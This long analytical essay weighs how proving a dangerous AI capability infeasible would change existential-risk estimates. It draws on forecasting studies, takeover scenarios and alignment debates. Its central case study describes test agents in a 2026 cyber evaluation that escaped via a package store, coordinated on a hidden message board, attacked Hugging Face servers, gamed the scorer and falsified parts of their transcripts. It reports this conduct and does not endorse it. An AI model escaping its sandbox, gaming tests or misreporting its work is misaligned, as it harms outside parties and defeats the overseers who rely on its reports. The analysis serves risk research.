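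In Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology meets two of RAND's four requirements, since machines that copy themselves would give the system physical power and free it from human maintenance. It also makes the attack fast and hard to see coming. Without it, the system has to get factories and robots through hacking, bribery and deception, which takes longer and gives people more chances to notice. Removing nanotechnology therefore weakens the case for a sudden takeover by a system with few resources much more than it weakens the case for a gradual takeover by systems that people have already put in charge of factories.

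Yudkowsky also replies that nobody can list all the options of something much cleverer than themselves. A spectator can predict that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, one could expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how, and ruling out one route would hardly change that expectation.

Nintil finds the strong form of this argument unconvincing, because people already know roughly what the laws of physics allow and can foresee the main steps a system would have to take, such as acquiring resources and protecting itself. The Go comparison is also flawed, because AlphaGo starts with as many options as its opponent, while each infeasible technology adds to the AI system's handicap, and even a brilliant player loses if the handicap is large enough. Someone who says that discovering a technology is infeasible could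 never lower the risk is no longer basing the risk estimate on what AI can do.

The effect of disproving nanotechnology depends on what a person believed would happen without it. Take three people who each think it 50% likely that nanotechnology is feasible, and ask them how likely a hostile superintelligence would be to take over (all figures illustrative):

| | If nanotechnology is feasible | If it isn't | Estimate before a disproof | Estimate after |
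|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to find another way | 99% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Thinks other ways are harder | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Can't see any other way | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Nanotechnology was an illustration for the person in the top row but close to a premise for the person in the bottom row, even if they called it an illustration. It is best to ask for these numbers before anyone has settled whether nanotechnology is feasible. An advocate who names a replacement for nanotechnology only after losing that argument invites the same suspicion CERN did when it changed its reasons for thinking black holes were safe, though the replacement may still be a good one.

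A disproof would also have to specify exactly what it ruled out. Living cells already build complicated molecules and copy themselves, so nobody can prove that all molecular machinery is impossible. A proof that engineers can't improve on biology would rule out Yudkowsky's tiny factories, but not engineered viruses.

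## Counting the harms that remain or grow without the capability

The worked example assumes that the residual risk is 2% whether or not C is feasible. Substitution is one reason it might differ. People may also do damage in failed attempts to develop C, lack protection that C would have given them, or stop monitoring AI because they have heard that the worst can't happen. Sometimes the infeasible capability is itself a safety measure.

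### Newport's argument about the chase

On 9 September 2026 several Anthropic employees wrote online that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

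The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence, because nobody knows how to and bigger language models won't be nearly enough. He also argues that their belief that they can makes them careless about the damage they do on the way, and that they could avoid this damage by building useful products under common-sense safety rules instead.

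The argument is more modest than its title. Newport writes that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that if they are, many technical innovations would still be needed to build them. He is arguing only that two companies can't build them yet with their methods. That is enough for the second claim, because a company in a hurry does the same damage whether its goal is impossible or fifty years off.

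This leaves risk in place without necessarily raising it, because companies would also pursue superintelligence if it were possible. The pursuit would do more harm where superintelligence is impossible only if it lasted longer or became more reckless. It might last longer, since nobody can end it by succeeding. If it carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year (an illustrative figure), ten years would add about 1% to the risk and forty years about 4%, though investors would probably lose patience before forty years had passed.

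Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". If that's right, most of the harm doesn't belong in an estimate of existential risk and has to be counted separately.

### The Hugging Face incident

Newport's main example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, but the company didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, which it had been testing.

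The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models, running as agents, had no direct internet access but could install software through a shared package store called Artifactory. They discovered they could also use it to leave each other messages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

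METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

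The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as proof of success. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. (METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.)

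Newport calls the experiments negligent, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this. Agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory in May, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They blocked the flaws they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise blames neglected basic engineering.

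OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary customers get. This is consistent with Newport's remark that millions of developers use similar agents with few problems.

Newport's account of the agents' behaviour is weaker. He wrote *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* in late July, a month before METR's evidence came out, and saw no surprising new capability, only an unpredictable language model whose odd plan a program had carried out. METR found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents also studied how to falsify their transcripts, and falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. *The Hugging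 Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but OpenAI traces why they tried partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing.

Newport's argument depends most on the claim that belief in superintelligence caused the recklessness, but that claim has the least support. Newport says OpenAI was desperate to make progress on a test it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. OpenAI says it was measuring what the models could do in order to design safeguards. A Financial Times report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, describes increasingly aggressive training in a race with Anthropic over cybersecurity, and warnings that this could end in a breakaway hack. That could be just commercial rivalry, which is how Newport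 read it in July. By September Newport had talked to more people connected with the companies and put more weight on their futurist ideas, while allowing that OpenAI's planned share sale may have played a part.

Persuading OpenAI that superintelligence is infeasible might have prevented the attack if futurist belief drove the experiments, but not if OpenAI wanted to beat a competitor. In either case, the attack needed no superintelligence, so it counts as a harm that remains without it. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected freely downloadable models to be capable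 of a similar attack within months, and safer laboratories would not prevent attacks that use those models.

### What the companies may be able to build

Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers such details. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

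Anthropic also had agents work on the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

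The disagreement is roughly over those conditions. Newport thinks several key ideas are missing. Anthropic concedes that its models still lag well behind people at choosing what to work on, and that getting past a stall might take a new idea. But it argues that big ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. The company calls full self-improvement "not inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

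Anthropic profits if people believe this claim, but its evidence is too specific to dismiss as a trope. The capability the evidence describes is also some way short of superintelligence. Even if a model trained its successor, the gains could shrink with each generation if returns to research were below the threshold needed to sustain them.

Newport's third claim weakens the first. Newport says that AI is more than language models, and cites self-driving cars, game-playing systems and AlphaFold as better designs. If other designs are that good, the limits of language models are not the limits of AI, and someone might reach superintelligence with a different design.

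### Races driven by belief

An impossible capability can still start a race, because people race based on what they believe. In *Are you really in a race?*, the researcher Haydn Belfield describes two American weapons programs that began with a mistake about a rival. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb, but the Nazis decided in 1942 not to mount a comparable effort. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles to close a "missile gap", but the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a build-up of its own. In Belfield's view, both programs mainly sped up dangerous developments.

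The German bomb is an imperfect parallel, because atomic bombs were feasible. The Americans built one, and their mistake was about a rival's programme rather than physics. The parallel does hold in one respect, since the true state of the German project had no influence on the race until somebody learned of it, and little even then. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Allied project because he feared a German bomb, and he asked to leave Los Alamos once it was evident, in late 1944, that the Germans had given up. Few of his colleagues did the same, and by then the project had money, momentum and other purposes.

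A proof of infeasibility would therefore have to persuade the racers, and that takes more than persuading a neutral observer. Suppose a government thinks that unless it hurries, there is a 50% chance that a rival will get superintelligence first. It then reads a proof that superintelligence is impossible and judges the proof 90% likely to be sound. If it would return to 50% should the proof fail, it still sees a 5% chance of losing. If it also thinks losing would be thirty times as bad as the accidents that come from hurrying, it will hurry whenever the chance is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. So it carries on. (All these figures are illustrative.)

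The post *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares AI developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If superintelligence is infeasible, the horse is empty, but the cities have still knocked holes in their walls to get it in.

Believing that superintelligence is possible can also slow people down. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after the models' escape from the test environment. Convincing the whole industry that superintelligence was impossible would remove both a reason for haste and a reason for caution. Whether total risk then rose would depend on which reason had influenced the industry more.

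### Losing a capability that also protects

A superintelligence that didn't destroy humanity might help it survive other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose, for illustration, that feasible superintelligence brings a 10% existential risk from AI but cuts all other existential risk from 5% to 2%. If superintelligence is infeasible, AI risk is 2% and other risk stays at 5%.

| | AI risk | Other risk | Rough sum | If independent |
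|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence feasible | 10% | 2% | 12% | 11.8% |
| Superintelligence infeasible | 2% | 5% | 7% | 6.9% |

Infeasibility still lowers total risk here, because it removes 8 points of AI risk and gives up 3 points of protection. The two worlds would be equally risky if AI risk in the feasible world were 5%, since 5% + 2% equals 2% + 5%. Below that, infeasibility raises total risk. If AI risk stayed at 10%, other risk in the infeasible world would have to reach 10% for the totals to be equal. In general, infeasibility raises total risk when the protection lost is greater than the AI risk removed.

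Two people who fully agree about the protection can still disagree about whether to welcome a proof that the capability is infeasible. If one puts AI risk at 10% and the other at 3%, the first should be relieved to see the proof and the second should be sorry.

The comparison also depends on the period considered. The danger of a new superintelligence probably comes mostly around the time it arrives, while asteroids and pandemics continue to threaten people afterwards. If the AI figures in the table are treated as one-off risks and the others as risks per century, infeasibility is still safer over one century, but feasibility is safer by the third. Over ten centuries, the total risk is about 26% if superintelligence is feasible and 41% if it isn't. This assumes that the protection lasts for a thousand years, which is a strong assumption for any technology.

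Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give protection against other catastrophes as one reason to work on AI safety. Citing earlier work by Yudkowsky, they argue that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate a wide range of protective measures. The AI would have to be safe, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would not run asteroid defences for people's benefit.

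They also argue that AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent, or even human-level. AI may also be able to protect people without reaching either level. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack code because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open-weight model. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so many that fixing them has become the bottleneck.

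These tools would still be available if superintelligence were proved infeasible, so the 3 points in the example should count only the protection that nothing weaker than superintelligence can supply. If weaker AI could provide 2 of the 3, other risk in the infeasible world would be 3%, and the break-even AI risk would fall from 5% to 3%. Infeasibility would therefore raise the risk in this way only if AI were fairly safe, other dangers were fairly large, and ordinary AI did little to reduce them. That combination is possible but not especially likely, at least over a single century.

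### When the impossible thing is safety

The arguments so far concern a dangerous capability that nobody can build. But aligning a very advanced AI system, or giving it goals its makers would endorse, might also be impossible. The forum post *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* suggests that this might have one advantage.

The post imagines an unaligned superintelligence that wants detailed control of the world, for example by sending tiny robots into people's brains to control how their neurons fire. One system probably couldn't hold and process enough information to do this everywhere, so it would have to delegate to helpers near the scene. Helpers able to manage something as complicated as a human being would need some independence, which gives the superintelligence its own alignment problem. If alignment is merely too hard for humans, the superintelligence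 may solve it and multiply its power through obedient helpers. If alignment is impossible, it can't trust its helpers, and some things will remain impossible for it. It couldn't trust a successor either, so it might hesitate to build a cleverer version of itself.

The post is candid that the core of this may be a truism. *If* humans are going to fail at alignment, it's better for the AI to fail too. But when alignment is only very difficult, humans might succeed. Let a be the chance that they do, and let the risk be D if they fail and zero if they don't. Let I be the risk if alignment is impossible. Impossible is better only if

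I < (1 − a) × D.

If, for illustration, a = 10% and D = 90%, the right-hand side is 81%. Untrustworthy helpers would have to lower the risk from 90% to below 81% to make up for the lost chance of human success. If they lowered it only to 85%, the risk would be higher than if alignment were possible.

There is good reason to expect a small reduction because, as the post concedes, a less capable unaligned superintelligence is "already bad enough". It could use a pathogen instead of putting robots in people's brains. A commenter added that alignment is probably a spectrum, with better techniques allowing safe delegation to more powerful systems. The post's author accepted this and replied that the risk jumps when humans fail to align their first AGI. Making alignment even harder would then weaken the AI only gradually, with no matching drop in danger.

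The Hugging Face attack also suggests that helpers can be useful without anyone having solved alignment. Nobody had designed those agents to cooperate on the attack, but one did much of the coordinating, handing out hundreds of assignments, and the group developed signals such as HOLD and VETO. Most of them were trying to fool the same scorer, and cooperation might have collapsed if their goals had conflicted. But copies of one model will often have similar goals.

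The impossibility of alignment might have a further advantage if people could prove it. A developer who thinks alignment is very difficult may gamble on solving it in time. A convincing proof that nobody can solve it would be a stronger argument for a ban than any made so far. This advantage would be lost if developers didn't believe the proof.

### Hearing "it can't be built" as "AI is safe"

In a July post, Newport told readers outside cybersecurity that there was "not much to personally worry about". In September, Newport called for intervention against the AI companies. The two positions are consistent, since a person can doubt superintelligence and still want strict rules for hacking agents. But someone who read only the July post would have seen the doubt and missed the call for rules.

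*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the usual predictions about superintelligence into a claim about the direction AI is taking and a claim about its speed and scale. Most sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. People become complacent when they take these arguments as reasons to doubt the direction as well, and stop preparing for systems that are merely better than today's at things like hacking hospitals. If the capability later proves feasible, they will be unprepared for that too.

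Some critics think superintelligence already draws attention away from current harms. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about workers, surveillance and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about control. One of O'Sullivan's examples is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models. If O'Sullivan is right, proving superintelligence infeasible could do some good by freeing lawmakers to deal with current harms.

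Attention could shift from one danger to another, but it doesn't do so automatically. People worried about dramatic dangers also fund some of the work on ordinary ones. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, exist largely because people worry about losing control of advanced AI. Donors who decided that this danger was imaginary might stop funding investigations of hacked servers.

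Complacency would have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a proof. In the running example, the proof lowers the observer's estimate from 8.4% to 2%. If neglect then doubled the remaining risk to 4%, the total would still be less than half the original estimate. Neglect would outweigh the benefit only if it more than quadrupled the remaining risk. For harms short of extinction, neglect could easily outweigh the benefit, because superintelligence was never their main source and the proof therefore does little to reduce them.

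## Setting the estimate and deciding what to do

One careful attempt to trace a disagreement about AI risk found that hardly any of it was about whether powerful AI is feasible, even though debates about AI risk often focus on what AI will be able to do.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field and were concerned about AI risk. Participants read, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to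 summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited new attention to AI from governments and the public, not anything the sceptics said. Each side could state the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Such stubbornness is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had taken part in similar projects reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and many of the rest said it was complicated.

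The study defined catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count, so these figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

### Whether and when

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

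The difference in feasibility figures contributed little to the gap. If we assume for simplicity that all the risk comes from powerful AI, the sceptics' conditional risk is 0.12/0.90, or about 0.13%, and the concerned group's is 20/0.88, or about 23%. If the two groups swapped feasibility figures, the concerned estimate would rise to about 20.5% and the sceptical one would stay at about 0.12%, so the gap would widen slightly.

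Timing mattered much more. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

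Rosenberg and colleagues don't calculate how much of the gap was about timing, but a rough estimate is possible for a wider set of bad outcomes that includes extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. The two groups' medians for these outcomes were 35% and 7.6% before 2100, a gap of about 27 points, and 40% and 30% over the next thousand years, a gap of 10 points. On this measure, the disagreement is nearly two-thirds smaller over the longer period. Some of that reduction reflects slow adoption rather than late arrival, and the proportion may be quite different for extinction alone, where the groups were furthest apart.

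The rest of the disagreement was mostly about what powerful AI would do. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and expected society to respond well to early signs of danger. A proof that powerful AI is infeasible could therefore lower a concerned participant's estimate by many percentage points, but could lower the median sceptic's estimate by at most 0.12 percentage points.

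### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The study ranked these questions by value of information, which is how far each possible answer would move an estimate, weighted by the chance of that answer.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and is considering a question with a 20% chance of the answer "yes". "Yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average movement is

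0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points.

(The study itself used a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes between very small probabilities.) The average of the two possible estimates is still 25%. If it were lower, the person would expect to become less worried and should lower the estimate now.

That example is about as good as the best question for the median concerned participant. Most questions did far worse. The table shows some of them, with each group's median answers:

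| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
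| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The METR question was the best for bringing the two sides together, but it would shrink a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction comes from the case where METR doesn't find the abilities in question, which would reassure the concerned participant. If METR did find them, the pair would end up further apart. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed part of what the question covers.

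The most striking row is mathematics, where AI has now solved several famous open problems. This has embarrassed many people who made claims about the limits of AI, but the participants had said in advance that such an event would hardly change their estimates of the risk. They disagreed about whether some other advances should raise or lower those estimates. Ten said a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some thought such growth would show that AI was becoming dangerously capable, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

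These conditional answers are not very reliable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%, but after about an hour the median answer was 17%. Even the newest forecasting tools may not help much yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

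### How the forecasters have done since

The 2023 project grew out of a 2022 tournament, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

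Later forecasts had similar problems. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of the fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2, which solved five, added only two. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

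Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Some people expected scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% in 2025, but they ended nearer 80%, which puzzled Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in the project's 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

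This record is not a good reason to discard the sceptics' risk estimates. Their 0.12% didn't depend on doubting that powerful AI would be developed. In the simplified calculation above, treating powerful AI as certain raises the estimate only to 0.13%. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. But faster progress should worry the sceptics somewhat, because it could bring forward dangers they expected only in later centuries.

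### Planning for the cases where action matters

Someone who can't settle whether capability C is feasible still has to decide what to do about it. Preparing for C wastes effort if C is impossible, but failing to prepare could be fatal if it is possible.

Take the running example, in which the risk is 10% if C is feasible and 2% if it isn't. Suppose better methods of controlling advanced AI would cut the conditional risk from 10% to 8% and do nothing if C is infeasible (all figures illustrative):

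| | C feasible | C infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 2% |
| Develop control methods | 8% | 2% |

The reduction in total risk is

P(feasible) × (10% − 8%).

If C is 80% likely to be feasible, the measure lowers the total risk by 1.6 percentage points, from 8.4% to 6.8%. For a sceptic who thinks C is only 10% likely to be feasible, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points, from 2.8% to 2.6%. That is an eighth of the benefit, but it is still a 1 in 500 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, which few public safety measures can offer.

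Doubting feasibility should also change which measures come first. Suppose control methods would lower the risk by 2 points if C is feasible and by nothing otherwise, while fixing the software that hospitals and power grids use would lower it by 0.5 points either way. Someone who thinks C is 80% likely to be feasible should put control methods first, since they would lower the risk by an expected 1.6 points. Someone who thinks it 10% likely should put the software first, since the expected reduction from control methods falls to 0.2 points. The two measures are equally useful at 25%.

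Garfinkel's talk *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of future. In a "bumper" scenario, people will be fine whatever they do. In a "waterfall" scenario, they are doomed whatever they do. In a "tightrope" scenario, the outcome depends on what they do. Garfinkel advises people working to reduce catastrophic AI risk to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope scenario, since their work makes no difference in the other two.

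This is good advice for choosing between safety projects, but it can mislead people about how much to spend. Suppose there's a 30% chance of being on the tightrope, and a project would raise the chance of survival there from 50% to 60%. The project raises the overall chance of survival by 3 percentage points, not 10. People who spend years imagining a scenario can easily forget that planning for it doesn't make it more likely.

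Some of the measures on Garfinkel's list suit uncertainty about feasibility especially well, such as shortening the time it would take to introduce protections if the need became clear. A government could draft emergency powers to halt a dangerous AI system, and decide who would use them, without restricting anybody yet. If C never arrives, the government has lost little. This approach works only if there is some warning, so it offers little protection against a capability that appears suddenly in a system already in wide use.

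### What a feasibility study is worth

Another response to uncertainty is to pay for research into whether C is feasible. In the running example there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Suppose that if C is infeasible, a study has a 50% chance of finding a convincing proof, and that if C is feasible it never finds one. There's then a 10% chance of a proof, which would lower the estimate from 8.4% to 2%. If the study finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 9.1%, because C is now more likely to be feasible. The average movement is

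0.1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 1.3 points.

Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for the possibility that a proof is wrong. If there's also a 5% chance of a flawed but convincing proof when C is feasible, a proof would lower the estimate only to 4.3%, and the estimate would move by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

However, changing an estimate is only useful if it changes what someone does. Suppose the control methods cost as much as society would pay to remove 1 point of risk. They're worth 1.6 points, so society should develop them even without the study. The error-free study has a 10% chance of producing a proof that makes them unnecessary, which would save their cost of 1 point. In the other 90% of cases, society develops them anyway, so the study is worth 0.1 points. If the methods cost a tenth as much, the study would be worth only 0.01 points, and it would be simpler to skip it and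 develop them. Feasibility research is most valuable when a decision is expensive, closely balanced, and able to wait for the answer.

Some studies may also bring the capability closer. The surest way to find out whether something can be built is to try to build it, and a near miss shows others what was missing. Even if researchers announce only that they succeeded, rivals learn that the effort is worth making. If the study in the example left people less time to prepare, and so raised the conditional risk from 10% to 10.2%, it would add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 points of risk, more than the 0.1 points it was worth.

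Studying a capability's limits mathematically is usually safer than trying to build it, though the study can reveal ways around those limits. Tests that try to draw out a system's full ability carry a risk somewhere between the two. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers can reduce the danger by working with small models, isolating them properly, and deciding beforehand who will see the results.

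Letting each laboratory make this judgment alone also makes it more likely that someone will run a harmful study. Suppose a study would do more harm than good, but each of ten laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Sensible bidders bid less to allow for this. Similarly, a laboratory that is alone in wanting to run a study should ask why no others want to, and lower its estimate of the study's value before deciding.

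### Real costs and tiny probabilities

One objection to planning for feasible cases is that, besides costing money, it occupies researchers who could be working on other problems, such as pandemics. Rules that slow AI down also delay any good it would do. If developing the control methods raised other risks by 0.3 points, someone who thinks C is 80% likely to be feasible would still expect a net reduction in risk of 1.3 points, while someone who thinks it 10% likely would expect a slight net increase.

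Preparing for an impossible danger can be harmful. Racing to build superintelligence before a rival does is one form of preparation, and the argument that unneeded preparation is "wasted but not fatal" doesn't support it, because the race itself can do damage.

A more philosophical objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of enormous harm can justify anything. Suppose C has only a one in a billion chance of being feasible. The control methods then have a 1 in 50 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that saves 0.16 lives on average, which justifies very little effort. But if we also count 10²⁰ people who might live in the future, the average rises to two billion lives, and almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile.

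Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance in a case like this, so the two billion is meaningless. The same effort would also do more good on other dangers that have better evidence behind them. These are reasons to ignore really tiny probabilities, or at least not to base decisions on them, but they don't justify ignoring a 10% chance that C is feasible.

Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought their own figures were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That may be right for cheap measures. But a measure that removes a fifth of the risk would lower a 20% risk by 4 percentage points and a 0.12% risk by only 0.024 points, so the two groups would have good reason to disagree about expensive measures.

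### Who has to prove what

Some people want those who warn about C to show that it is feasible. Others want those trying to build advanced AI to show that C is infeasible, or that they won't produce it.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups in the collaboration accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer.

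One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that the concerned group bears the burden of proof because it predicts a break with history: nobody has ever built AGI, or any technology that could kill everyone. Another added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Thorstad also puts the burden on those who predict an intelligence explosion, while Price puts it on those who would dismiss a risk to everyone.

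Much of this dispute comes from treating belief and action as one question. When it comes to belief, nobody needs to win by default. The evidence may support a probability of 10% or 80%, and an observer can simply use that number. When it comes to action, the evidence needed depends on what the action costs. If a measure costs the equivalent of c points of risk and saves b points when C is feasible, it's worthwhile when

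P(feasible) > c/b.

A measure that saves 2 points and loses 0.2, such as a duty to report dangerous test results, is worth taking if C has at least a 10% chance of being feasible. A measure that saves 2 points and loses 1.5 is worth taking only if that chance is at least 75%. So someone who wants to ban all advanced AI research needs much stronger evidence that C is feasible than someone who wants companies to report accidents.

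Putting the whole burden of proof on either critics or developers would work badly. Critics can prove conclusively that C is feasible only by pointing to a system that has it, so if they had to prove feasibility first, the danger would already exist by the time they could. Developers can hardly ever prove that no level of investment would make C feasible, so requiring them to would amount to a ban.

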